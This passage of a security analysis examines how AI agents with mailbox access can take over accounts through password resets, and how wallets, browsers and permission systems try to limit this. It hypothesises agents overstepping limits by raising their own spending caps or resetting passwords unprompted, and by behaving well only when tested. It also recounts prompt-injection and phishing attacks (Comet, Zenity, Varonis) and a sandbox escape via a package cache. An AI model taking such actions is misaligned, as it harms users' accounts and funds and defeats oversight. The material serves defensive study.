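Human support agents do not always verify a requester's identity before making such a change, although The Next Web states that one would have done so here. Apple's staff let Honan's attackers in, and some of the desks that Amft and colleagues wrote to restored access without asking any questions. The M&S case is weaker evidence because the company's chairman never said that a desk was involved, though the intruders evidently deceived someone. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told KrebsOnSecurity that AI support bots are as eager to help as human staff and as vulnerable to persuasion.

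If Meta's explanation is correct, a clerk using the same recovery system might have done no better. The clerk would have entered the new address, seen the system accept it, and perhaps assumed the system had made the comparison.

The stronger argument for human staff is that they don't all repeat the same mistake. Meta's total averages up to 460 accounts a day over the 44 days between 17 April and 31 May. Some clerks would probably have become suspicious or mentioned the odd requests to a colleague, whereas a software flaw works for every attacker until someone fixes it. The flaw is quicker to stop, though, because Meta could switch off its tool in a day and no company can retrain a support department that fast. The number of mistakes is also a poor measure of the harm, since M&S expected to lose £300 million in profit after what may have been a single successful impersonation.

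Meta had argued that AI would be better than people at protecting accounts. In its March announcement, it said a different AI system had stopped a takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless to a human reviewer. Some of the stolen Instagram accounts must have shown a similar pattern. Meta did not say in its letter whether that system was monitoring those accounts.

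Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, argues that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job, because Meta has probably blocked this tactic but there are many others that nobody can block as a class. He may well be right about language models, but the Instagram case is uncertain evidence for it, because an ordinary web form with the same bug would have given away the same accounts. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift made a narrower complaint to Reuters, that Meta gave the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". His remedy would be a check in ordinary code that the model cannot bypass. That is better than trusting the model's judgement, but Meta says there was supposed to be such a check and it did not work.

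### A route through somebody else's agent

The owners of the stolen accounts had not given an agent too much access. The agent belonged to Meta. In the notation of the access graph, the fault created this route into any Instagram account that the tool served and that had no second factor:

{account name, any mailbox} → Instagram account

Account names are public, and anyone can open a mailbox. The route therefore started from things the owner did not control, and she could not have closed it by sorting her own resources into safe and dangerous. Suppose she had an agent that spring and had forbidden it to use Instagram, her main mailbox or her phone. With a newly opened mailbox and access to Meta's support tool, the agent could still have reached her Instagram account. A second factor or a working check at Meta would have protected the account, but neither is a decision about what her agent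 may use.

She could have forbidden the agent to contact support, which would have closed the route for her agent, though not for strangers. That rule would be hard to live with, because dealing with customer service is much of what people want from an assistant, and on many sites the support chat is a button on the same page as the order. A rule against contacting only the support desks of companies whose accounts matter to her would be less restrictive. To write it, she would need to know what each desk can change, which she couldn't learn from the resource category "customer support".

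An analyst trying to bound the agent's authority, in Miller's sense, would have had a similar problem. For about six weeks, Meta sent some reset links to addresses other than the one on file, although the analyst could reasonably have assumed that it never did.

Microsoft's clean source principle would place the duty on Meta, because it runs the desk. Meta's tool took requests from people who had not logged in, even though one of the accounts it served belonged to a military official.

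Inside a company, an agent may not need to impersonate anyone. An office agent that writes from an employee's chat account already appears to the IT desk as that employee, with the right name, department and manager. If it gets locked out of the expense system halfway through a claim, it could ask the desk for a reset. Its permission to send chat messages allows that request as well as a question about the printer.

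## A spending limit guarded by an emailed code: Circle's agent wallets, 2026

An agent that books a train and a hotel also has to pay for them. Its user has forbidden it to use her bank account, and if she gave it her card, it could spend up to the card's limit. An agent wallet is a compromise: it holds a modest sum that the agent can spend within limits the owner sets. Circle, which issues the digital dollar token USDC, launched one on 11 May 2026. The owner changes the limits using a code sent by email, so the limits are secure only if her mailbox is.

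### How the wallet works

USDC moves over blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, and anyone who can use a wallet's cryptographic key can spend the wallet's funds. Circle (2026) argues in its launch post that developers without a wallet made for agents tend to write the key into the agent's code, lend the agent an account designed for people, or approve payments by hand. Circle's wallet splits the key into two shares and needs both to sign a payment. According to Circle's overview, the agent never sees either share, and Circle cannot move the money without the owner's authorisation. Circle advertises the wallet for uses such as assistants that book flights or pay for subscriptions within a budget.

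To log in, the owner gives an email address, and Circle sends a one-time code to it. Entering the code opens a session during which the agent can make payments without another code. Circle checks each payment against the owner's rules before carrying it out.

The owner can cap spending per transaction, day, week and month. An example in Circle's October instructions uses caps of 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 USDC. If the owner sets no cap, a default of 100 USDC a month applies, according to Circle's instructions of 1 December. The owner can also allow or block particular recipients and contracts (programs on the blockchain that handle tokens). One limit of these lists is that a new rule does not cancel an approval the wallet has already given someone to withdraw tokens, and that person can use it without passing through Circle's checks.

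Anyone with an open session can read the spending caps, but setting or resetting one requires a second emailed code. The session is on the agent's computer, so without this check the agent could raise its own cap. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara and file X applies to money too, because a spending limit offers little protection if the agent can change it.

### Two codes, one mailbox

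Circle sends the second code to the same address as the first. The expressions that Wang and colleagues used for websites show the consequence. Let L stand for a logged-in session, E for the ability to read codes sent by email, and C for a change to the cap:

L ⇐ E

C ⇐ L ∧ E

Substituting E for L in the second line gives

C ⇐ E

Changing the cap requires a session and a code, and the mailbox provides both.

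Suppose the wallet holds 1,000 USDC and the default cap applies. An agent with an open session but no access to the mailbox can spend at most 100 USDC in a month. If it can also read the mailbox, it can spend all 1,000. A user who judged the two resources separately would probably accept both, because the wallet has a cap and the mailbox contains no money.

The last expression also shows that nobody needs to give the agent the wallet. If the agent can read the mailbox and run Circle's software, it can log in by itself. A user who gave an agent her mailbox in April and opened a wallet with the same email address in May would have increased the agent's authority without changing any of its permissions.

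The agent might raise the cap without bad intent. Two nights in a hotel usually cost more than 100 USDC, so the default cap would stop the booking, and an overeager agent might treat the cap as another obstacle to finishing the job. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale University found that nine of the ten leading models they tested could be led to lift a cap of this type.

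The owner has little recourse after a payment goes through. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) state that Circle cannot reverse a blockchain payment, and they limit Circle's liability to $250 where the law allows. They also make the owner responsible for whatever an agent does with the access she gave it, "even without your specific instructions".

The wallet's balance limits losses, and no emailed code can raise it. An owner who keeps only 150 USDC in the wallet can lose only 150, as long as the agent cannot add money. Circle lets owners buy USDC by card through an outside provider, so she would also have to keep her saved cards away from the agent.

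Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet* describes a wallet for agents on Base, a blockchain developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Like Circle's wallet, it uses an emailed code for login. The documentation presents this as a way to keep private keys out of the agent's context, the text the model works from. This is a real benefit because an agent cannot leak a key it has never seen. But if the agent reads the mailbox that receives the login code, the code can end up in the same context.

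### How the advice changed

Circle knew from the start that an agent might read the codes. In its login instructions on launch day, Circle noted that an agent with access to the owner's inbox could "authenticate on your behalf and perform all wallet operations", and that by default only the owner receives the code. Its quickstart guide for new users had the same wording on 20 June.

The note accurately described the consequences of giving an agent access to the inbox, but did not advise against doing so. An owner tired of typing codes could have read it as describing a convenient feature. Its first sentence even stated, misleadingly, that an agent could operate the wallet only if it had access to the login email address. The owner could instead enter the code herself and let the agent use the session.

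By 23 October, Circle had replaced the note in its login instructions with a warning that begins "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." It says that anyone who can read the inbox can log in to the wallet and do anything with it, "including changing your spending policies". It tells owners to enter the code themselves. Circle's quickstart had the same warning by 25 October. Neither page gives a reason for the change.

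The risk had not changed. "All wallet operations" already covered changes to the caps, but an owner could easily have missed this in May, when the note did not mention them. The omission mattered because the caps are the main reason to think the wallet is safe. Circle promises in its overview that "Your agent operates only within rules you define", but this is true only if the agent cannot read the owner's codes.

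Circle also lengthened sessions from 7 days to 28 over the same period. An owner who keeps a wallet open all year now enters about 13 login codes instead of 52, which makes the advice easier to follow. However, a thief who copies a session can use it for longer, though the cap still applies if the thief cannot read the mailbox.

An owner might not see the warning, because the quickstart also offers a guided setup in which she pastes a prompt into her agent and the agent fetches the instructions. An owner who had connected her mailbox to the agent months earlier might set up a wallet this way without reading any of Circle's pages herself.

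### A code entered and an approval given

A correct code proves only that a person or program obtained a recent message sent to the owner's address, not that the owner read it or knew which limit the code would confirm. According to Circle's terms, the company "does not distinguish between human-initiated and agent-initiated transactions" and cannot verify whether the owner authorised a request made with valid credentials. The terms still treat the agent's actions as the owner's, so a code the agent entered can bind her legally even if she never approved the change.

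The problem remains even when only the owner reads the mailbox. Circle publishes instruction files for agents, called skills. In mid-May, Circle's *Skill* for spending policies instructed the agent to request the change, ask the owner for the emailed code and enter it for her. Circle's *Skill* for logging in used a similar procedure. The agent was also supposed to confirm the new spending limits with the owner first, and if it stated them accurately, it would have had her approval. But if the agent misstated the limits, by mistake or because of a planted instruction, she could have supplied a valid code for a change she had never agreed to. She might have noticed if the email stated the new limits, but the spending policy file mentions only a code and a short prefix that matches the code to the request.

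Another Circle skill was stricter in the same week. It told agents never to handle, store or request one-time codes, according to Gen Agent Trust Hub's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), a security audit dated 11 May. Instead, the agent wrote out the exact command for changing the spending limit, and the owner ran it on her own computer. skills.sh's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), an entry in a directory of skills, still describes the owner entering a code in her own terminal.

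The stricter procedure is better because the owner can read the new limits in the command she runs, though she may give them as little attention as people give frequent permission prompts. But the procedure depends on the agent following the file's instructions. If the agent has access to the mailbox and ignores them, Circle still receives a valid code and can't tell whether the owner or the agent submitted it.

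Better evidence of approval would show that the owner agreed to the specific limit. For example, Circle could show her the new cap on a device the agent does not control, ask her to sign it there, and keep the signed record. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already does part of this for purchases. If someone disputes a transaction, the protocol's records can show what information each participant received, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). According to the article's headline, however, the protocol is "no help" when an agent buys something the user did not approve.

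EconoTimes' *Circle and Proof Plan USDC Checkout With Buyer Approval for AI Agents* (2026) describes a demonstration of purchase approval that Circle planned with Proof, an identity-verification company. Before an agent pays, the merchant would receive evidence of the buyer's identity and her signed approval of the order. A similar signature could protect changes to the spending limit, provided the agent could not produce it. If the signing key were on the laptop where the agent works, and the agent could use it without her, a signature would be no better evidence of her approval than an emailed code.

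### Keeping the agent out of the mailbox

Circle's advice protects the wallet because an agent that cannot read the codes cannot use them to open a session or raise the cap. The owner's limits hold even if the agent tries to exceed them. The owner only has to enter a code about once a month and whenever she changes a rule.

To follow the advice, the owner may have to do more than leave her mailbox unconnected, because an agent in her browser may find her webmail already open.

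How much usefulness an agent loses by being kept out of its owner's email, as Circle advises, depends on its task. Some agents buy data or computing power from other programs for a fraction of a cent per request. They have little use for email, so they lose almost nothing. Circle also advertises the wallet for booking flights. An agent doing that would lose much more, because airlines send confirmations and schedule changes by email. It could buy a ticket and never find out that the flight had been rescheduled.

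The word "unrestricted" seems to imply that some access to the mailbox is acceptable, perhaps to a folder that never receives Circle's codes. But the warning does not specify which restrictions would be enough, and its last sentence is an instruction for the owner to enter the code herself "instead of giving your agent access to your email", with no mention of partial access.

The owner could also log in to the wallet with a second email account that the agent cannot read, while the agent keeps using her main mailbox. The cap would then hold, and the agent could still help with the trip. She would have to make sure that the agent could not use the main mailbox to reset the second account's password. The loops that Kraus and colleagues found among students' mailboxes suggest that this is easy to get wrong.

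But a second address would protect only the wallet. Password resets for her other accounts would still arrive in the mailbox the agent reads, unless she moved those accounts to the second address too or gave the agent its own mailbox.

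## Browser agents that block some kinds of site but read webmail

Circle could tell its customers to keep agents out of their mailboxes because a wallet works without mail. Companies that sell browser agents would find that harder, because going through email is among the chores people most want these agents to do. A browser agent reads pages, clicks and types in a web browser, often one where its user is already logged in. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each built browser agents and treated some sites as more dangerous than others. All three have given banks special treatment, but none names webmail among the sites that need it.

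### Anthropic's blocked categories

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Claude operate its user's browser. During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked it from financial services, adult content and pirated content, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. The rule for financial sites now seems to be looser. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude still cannot open adult or pirate sites, but it can open a financial site after asking permission. But Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked by default. The safety page's rule is more specific and probably accurate, though a user who had read only the troubleshooting page would think Claude couldn't open her bank's site.

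The list of blocked sites seems to mix two kinds of risk. An agent could do damage on a bank's site, whereas on a pirate site it is more likely to pick up hostile instructions. Webmail carries both risks, because strangers can send it text and the agent can use the mailbox to get into other accounts.

Anthropic also recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, and its examples are banking, healthcare and government, but not email. The same page advises against using the agent on sites that contain other people's personal information, which, read literally, would rule out almost any inbox.

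Anthropic protects mail mostly through rules about actions. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars Claude from permanently deleting emails or following instructions it finds in them, which implies that Claude may open the mailbox. The guide also bars Claude from making purchases or creating accounts. The user with a conference to attend could have the agent compare hotels and find the message about check-in, but she would have to open the hotel account and pay herself. The ban on creating accounts also slows the growth of her access graph.

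A password reset, however, involves an account that already exists. The rule that comes closest to covering it requires Claude to get the user's explicit permission before entering potentially sensitive information on a website. A reset code or a new password ought to count, provided Claude recognises it as sensitive. Claude can also sign in through 1Password, which fills in the login itself and keeps passwords and one-time codes out of the model's context. But an agent that reads the inbox can still see any code that a site sends by email.

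### Google's readable and writable origins

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one web origin (roughly, one site) from reading or changing a page from another. A news site, for example, cannot read the bank balance in the next tab. An agent weakens this protection because it can read one tab and type in another.

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google planned to restore some of it. For each task, Chrome keeps a set of origins whose content the agent may read and a set where it may also click and type. A component called a gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. It never sees the content of web pages, so text on a hostile page cannot influence it directly. If Oᵣ is the set of all readable origins and O_w the set of writable ones, then

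O_w ⊆ Oᵣ

and the agent can carry data only from Oᵣ into O_w.

Suppose that for the booking task the agent can read the user's mailbox and write to the rail and hotel sites. It can read every reset code that arrives, but it can enter codes only at those two sites. Wang and colleagues found that access to the mailbox alone was enough to open most of the accounts they tested when no second factor was required. Here the agent could open two accounts at most, and it could not open the user's cloud storage unless the gating function allowed that site. A fixed list of allowed and forbidden sites cannot limit access this way, because the same list has to cover every task.

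The sets help less against an outsider who requested the reset himself. He needs only the code, which he could receive through any writable site he can view.

Google also launched only part of the design at first. Parker writes that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so Chrome could not yet mark a mailbox as read-only. Google Cloud describes similar limits for auto browse, Chrome's agent feature.

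Chrome also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives a description of each proposed action but no page content, and vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites, and before it signs in with a stored password. The agent also tries to pause before it completes a purchase or sends a message. Sending mail should therefore trigger a question, but Parker lists no confirmation for reading it. Parker gives no attack success rates. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break through the boundaries.

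Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven browsers with AI features in late January and early February 2026. In several, they found that the same-origin policy had become only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Using their own test pages, they carried out a complete attack in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, in which one origin stole data from another. They found the preconditions for such a theft in Chrome with Gemini, in Claude in Chrome, and in Comet, the browser of the AI search company Perplexity. Google had therefore not fully restored the old boundary about two months after Parker's post, at least in the configuration they tested. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection, but their agents could do less.

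### OpenAI's logged-out mode and supervised sites

OpenAI's main distinction in Atlas was between logged-in and logged-out use. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in which the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies, the small files that keep people logged in, and could enter the user's accounts only with her specific approval. In logged-in mode, the agent could use the sites where she was signed in, but it paused on sensitive ones, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure she was watching. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* presented both the logged-out mode and the pauses as safeguards against the risks of giving an agent access to logged-in sites.

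Access to webmail was close to all or nothing. A logged-out agent could not read the inbox, which blocked any attack that started there. Once logged in, the agent could read every email, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it had to wait for the user to watch. Willison complained that OpenAI's main defence seemed to be a user who watched the agent carefully at all times. That became even less likely in February 2026, when the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* announced a more persistent agent for tedious jobs that few people would sit and watch, such as going through hundreds of emails.

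OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its functions into other products, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. One is a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app. It keeps its own logins and by default asks before the agent uses a new website, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Another is an extension that uses the logins in the user's own Chrome. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists Gmail as one of the sites the extension is meant for.

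OpenAI also offers a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer. An early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* restricted it to public pages, with no sign-in and no payments. Even then, ChatGPT could combine those pages with details from a connected email account, for example to track a package. This combination was fairly safe because the browser could not sign in anywhere with codes the agent saw in the mail.

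The restriction ended on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck, a technology news site. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user can sign in through a form whose contents the model cannot see, and the session stays open for later tasks until it expires. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new site. It asks again before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a commitment, such as a booking, a payment or possibly a change to an account. ChatGPT asks the same question before opening a webmail site as before opening a site with train times, and once the user agrees, it can read her messages without asking again.

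### Why webmail stays on the allowed side

Any of the three companies could quickly add the large webmail services to a blocklist, but their agents could then no longer do most of what people want from an assistant. The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) points out that an agent cannot tidy an inbox without full access to it. A blocked agent would also struggle with errands like the conference trip, which require information from email even though managing email is not their purpose.

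Companies can restrict an agent's access to bank websites and lose little. Because shops accept cards, an agent can shop, book travel and file receipts for months without opening a bank's website. Mailboxes are also dangerous, but companies can't restrict them as easily because agents use them constantly.

Agents can do some errands without access to the user's accounts. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, told The News International that he had booked a rental car through an agent without giving it access to his account with the rental company. He advises people trying out several agents not to give any of them permanent access to email. That is sensible for a trial, but it doesn't address agents whose job is to handle email.

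### Codes and credentials that left the mailbox

In *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), Chaikin and Sahib described a flaw they had found in the browser Comet. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. In their demonstration, a user who was logged in to Gmail asked Comet to summarise a web page on which a stranger had hidden instructions. The agent followed them and read a login code in the user's mailbox. The stranger received the code and could use it to take over the user's Perplexity account. A rule against financial sites would not have stopped the attack, because no bank was involved.

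Perplexity released a first fix two days after Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Brave found the fix incomplete a day later, concluded on 13 August that the flaw was repaired, and published its report on 20 August. It then learned from further tests that the flaw was still not fully fixed. Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers check each action against the user's request, ask before sensitive steps, and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. They also asked why a browser should be able to open the user's email when the task is to summarise a discussion page. Google's origin sets, announced that December, would address this directly, because a properly working gating function would not count the mailbox as relevant to the task.

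The security company Zenity reported a broader result in *Claude in Chrome* (2026). In its demonstration, a victim asked Claude to summarise recent messages, and one hostile email among them led to the takeover of the victim's Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts. The code or link that opened each account had arrived in the victim's open Gmail inbox. Taking over the Claude.ai account exposes further data and services, since it holds earlier chats and uploaded files and may be connected to Google Drive, a calendar and Gmail itself. Zenity also had the victim's Drive files shared with an outside account, which would have kept its access even if the victim changed their password.

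Zenity sent Anthropic two reports, in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classed the first as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme. When it published the findings, Zenity wrote that the risks persisted, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes them as unpatched. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and it gives neither a success rate nor the version of Claude it attacked. The reports also predate the models with Anthropic's best published results, so they are weak evidence about those models.

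SecurityWeek also covers Zenity's work on Atlas, where a restriction on purchases failed. Atlas could not place an Amazon order itself, but Amazon's shopping assistant placed it, with delivery to the attacker's address. As with Meta's support tool, the attack went through another company's agent. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but SecurityWeek saw no easy patch because the attack relied on an agentic browser's intended functions.

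The data-security company Varonis got an email agent to give away credentials without hiding any instructions. In tests for *Phishing for Lobsters* (June 2026), Varonis gave the agent a Gmail mailbox filled with invented business mail and sent it phishing messages. When an outsider posing as the team lead asked for access to a test system, the agent searched the mailbox and sent him mock cloud keys, database passwords and server logins. It also sent a list of 247 customers in response to a casual request from another supposed colleague. Both leaks occurred even under a strict configuration with instructions to verify identities. Varonis tested one model from Google and one from OpenAI and found both susceptible to this kind of deception.

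The agent was much better at spotting technical tricks. It refused to grant access to a malicious application disguised as a timesheet service. Under the strict configuration it rejected a fake gift card page immediately, while under the looser one it entered made-up details before recognising the fraud. Varonis ran only four scenarios and does not report how often it repeated them, so the results show that such leaks can happen but not how common they are.

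Adding safety instructions about email reduced the failures but did not reliably prevent credential leaks. Varonis therefore also recommends controls outside the model. A person should approve the first message to any new address, and an agent should have less access to company data when an external message started the task. The approval rule would have stopped both leaks if the person had noticed that the address was not the colleague's.

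### What the newer figures measure

The developers can reply that these demonstrations are quickly becoming outdated. Anthropic has tested mailbox attacks since the pilot, when one test email contained instructions to delete other messages for "mailbox hygiene". Its published results have improved a great deal since then.

| Test | System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Claude in Chrome before new safeguards | 23.6% |
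| Same test | With new safeguards | 11.2% |
| Internal test of known effective techniques | Configuration with Opus 4.8 | Under 0.08% |
| 129 browser scenarios | Opus 5 | 0% |
| General test by Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Same test | Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The last three rows come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in an evaluation first developed for the pilot succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the separate safeguards that screen for attacks. The tests differ, so the percentages do not show a single trend, but giving a current model access to a mailbox is clearly less risky than it was in 2025.

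The true success rate is hard to estimate from 129 scenarios with no successes. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, each tried once, a true success rate of p would produce no successes with probability (1 − p)¹²⁹. That probability falls to 5% only when p is about 2.3%, so the test cannot exclude rates somewhat below that. Real attacks are also not a random sample, because attackers search for a message that works and then send it to many people. At a rate of 0.08%, an attack on a million mailboxes with agents in them would succeed about 800 times. When Anthropic published results for the earlier Opus 4.5, it wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

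Resistance to planted instructions may also do little to prevent the failures that Varonis found. Those messages looked like ordinary requests from colleagues, and the agent wrongly trusted the sender.

Confirmations help here because they apply to an action whether a hidden command or a polite lie led to it. Asking the user before each message to a stranger could have kept Varonis' mock credentials in the mailbox. But an agent does not normally ask before reading a code, and by the time it does ask, it may already have what it needs. Zenity's demonstration also worked in the mode where Claude asked before acting, because some steps did not require approval. And users may not read the requests closely, as Anthropic found with the permission prompts in Claude Code.

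### When nobody has tricked the agent

All the percentages in the table depend on an attacker. They count how often an agent obeys an instruction that somebody has planted for it. If M stands for misuse of the mailbox and I for a planted instruction, the tests estimate

P(M | I)

whereas the risk from an overeager agent, or from one with aims of its own, is

P(M | not I)

Neither number limits the other. An agent could ignore every hostile email in the test and still reset the password to the user's old hotel account when a login fails, just to finish the booking. A classifier that scans incoming text for attacks would find nothing, since the only message involved is a real reset email from the hotel.

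Some of the safeguards still apply. Even if the agent came up with the plan itself, an origin set blocks a reset at an unrelated site, and a confirmation step still comes before the agent enters a new password. Google's critic is less certain to help, because a reset that lets the agent finish the booking serves the user's stated goal. Anthropic's automatic screening suits this case better because it checks each action for risk as well as for hidden instructions, although the similar classifier in Claude Code missed some overeager actions.

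There is little public evidence about whether agents misuse mail unprompted. The News International mentions that Muse, Meta's personal assistant, sent unsolicited emails at least once, but gives no details of what led to it. A direct test would lock an agent out of an account, leave it access to the mailbox that receives the account's password-reset emails, and count how often it resets the password without asking. Some users would welcome the reset, so the test would need a version in which the user has told the agent to leave that account alone. If an agent has its own aims, a good result would still be hard to interpret, because the agent might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

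If the agent browses while logged out and has no other access to the mailbox, this uncertainty doesn't arise, but the agent misses the hotel's message about check-in.

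## Permissions set by task or by combination instead of by resource

If a user puts the mailbox on a fixed list of allowed resources so the agent can book a trip, the agent still has access to the mailbox the next day, when it is only looking up a recipe. One alternative is to set permissions for each task, as Google planned to do for websites in Chrome. Another is to leave most resources available but forbid dangerous combinations of them. Both approaches can remove a lot of unnecessary access, but neither alone solves the mailbox problem, because sign-up codes and password resets still arrive in the same inbox.

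### Permissions computed from the task

Employers mostly grant access by role. An accountant gets everything an accountant might need, because changing permissions for each task would take too much staff time. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text. A program can read the text, predict which permissions the task needs, and release only those credentials before the agent starts.

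Noyan tested the idea on 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the permissions it requires, from a set of fifteen that includes reading a database, reading email and sending email outside the company. The agent gets a permission only if the permission passes three checks. First, a ceiling limits which permissions each department can ever use. Second, a classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, estimates from a task's wording whether it needs each permission, and the system requires more confidence for riskier permissions. Finally, a few rules forbid certain pairs of permissions.

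The remaining 100 tasks served as the test. An agent's exposure is three points for each high-risk permission it has, two for each medium-risk permission and one for each low-risk permission, so an agent with all fifteen permissions has 31 points.

| Checks in use | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
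| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

Role-based access left most of the exposure in place, and the classifier removed most of the remainder. But removing a permission the task needed improves the score as much as removing one it didn't need, so the last column matters as much as the middle one.

The classifier's grants averaged 4.89 points per task, of which only 0.53 were unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.36 of the 31 points, so even a perfect classifier could have removed no more than about 86% of the total. Nearly all the remaining exposure is access the tasks require, which for the conference trip would include the mailbox.

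Reading email is a single permission in this scheme, so a task that needs one message gets access to all of them. Noyan concludes that coarse permissions now limit the results more than the classifier does, and suggests splitting database access by how sensitive the data are. The same argument applies to email, which was one of the three permissions the classifier most often granted unnecessarily.

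All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the design was not tested against attacks. The tasks came from one invented company whose departments appear in both the training and the test set. Like Google's gating function, the classifier is never given what the agent reads later, so the design should resist hostile email fairly well. Text planted in the task description could still widen the permissions.

### What withholding a credential guarantees

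Noyan argues that a credential the agent never received "cannot be misused", however capable or deceptive the agent is. This is an advantage over monitoring, which has to recognise misuse when it happens. The claim is true of the credential, but the user cares about the account behind it, which the agent may still be able to misuse without holding the credential.

Suppose the system withholds the password to her cloud storage but grants the mailbox. The agent can then replace the password through an emailed reset. In the notation of the access graph, let G be the set of granted resources and x the storage account. Then

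x ∉ G, but if mailbox ∈ G and {mailbox} → x is a route, x ∈ R(G)

The guarantee extends to the account only if the agent cannot get a replacement credential. The agent may well be unable to get one for a company database whose administrator issues every token by hand, but it can for most of the websites in the surveys of account recovery, unless the owner has turned on a second factor. Noyan's score would not reflect this difference, because it gives email the same weight regardless of what the mailbox can reset.

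*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a proposal from October 2026, bases its guarantees on the assumption that every route by which the agent can act passes through the service that issues its permissions. The paper calls this its most demanding assumption. Such a service can count the permissions it has issued, but not a password that a shop sends to the inbox. Other permitted channels can also give the agent a way out. In OpenAI's 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the agent got out through a cache of software packages, the only network service open to it.

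### Whole mailboxes and single messages

A mailbox permission is safer if it covers fewer messages. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five levels at which a developer can limit an agent. The examples in the table apply these levels to the step in which the hotel emails a sign-up code.

| What the limit applies to | Example |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent sees | The agent has a mail tool but no banking tool |
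| When it may call a tool | It may search the mail only after it has submitted the hotel's form |
| The arguments of the call | It may search only for messages from the hotel |
| The data that come back | The tool returns the code and leaves out the rest of the message |
| What it may delegate | A helper agent receives the code but no access to the mailbox |

A list of allowed and forbidden resources works only at the level of tools. The paper describes this as a common weakness of current systems, because removing some tools does not limit what the remaining ones can do. It also describes permission for an "email API", the whole interface through which programs use a mailbox, as too broad.

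Limits can get lost when one agent hands work to another. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, and the agent passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was only to read. The finance agent, which has valid credentials, makes the payment.

For the mailbox, the limits on arguments and returned data matter most, but the mail companies' own permissions have been coarser. Through 2025, the standard scopes for reading Gmail and Outlook each covered the entire mailbox. Google and Microsoft each also had a narrower scope that showed details such as the sender and subject but withheld the message text. Neither company had a scope that let a program read only one folder or one sender's messages.

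The narrower scope would hide the text of messages, including reset links and the hotel's new check-in time, but it would still show the one-time codes that some services put in the subject line. With these scopes, an agent that has to read any message in full gets permission to read every message, including those with reset links.

A developer can still set a finer limit by putting a mail tool between the agent and the mailbox. The tool holds the broad token and passes on only messages from the hotel and the rail company. The agent could then reset the hotel account password but not the cloud storage password. This works only if the agent cannot obtain the token or open the same mailbox in a browser. Somebody must also know which senders to allow, and a user who asks for "two nights in a hotel" has not named one.

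### Rules about combinations

Combination rules are based on the observation that a harmful act usually requires several conditions at once. The best-known version, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), names three: access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider may have written, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow an instruction planted in the text and send the private data to an attacker. Willison doubts that products for detecting such attacks are good enough, since a filter that catches 95% of them still fails against an attacker who can keep trying. He advises users to avoid the combination.

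A tool that can read and send email has all three ingredients by itself. In one of Willison's examples, an email contains instructions for the assistant to forward its owner's password reset emails to a stranger and then delete them from the inbox.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. In one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
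- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, such as having a person approve its actions. The rule covers any change, whereas Willison's version covers only sending data out. That broader scope makes the rule more useful here, because a password reset may do damage without sending any data to an outsider.

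A developer can apply the rule without an access graph and without knowing how any service recovers its accounts, which was the hardest thing to learn in the earlier cases. If a stranger's email leads an unsupervised agent to reset the cloud storage password, the agent has read untrustworthy text, used a private mailbox and changed an account. The rule forbids that combination even if no one had thought of resets.

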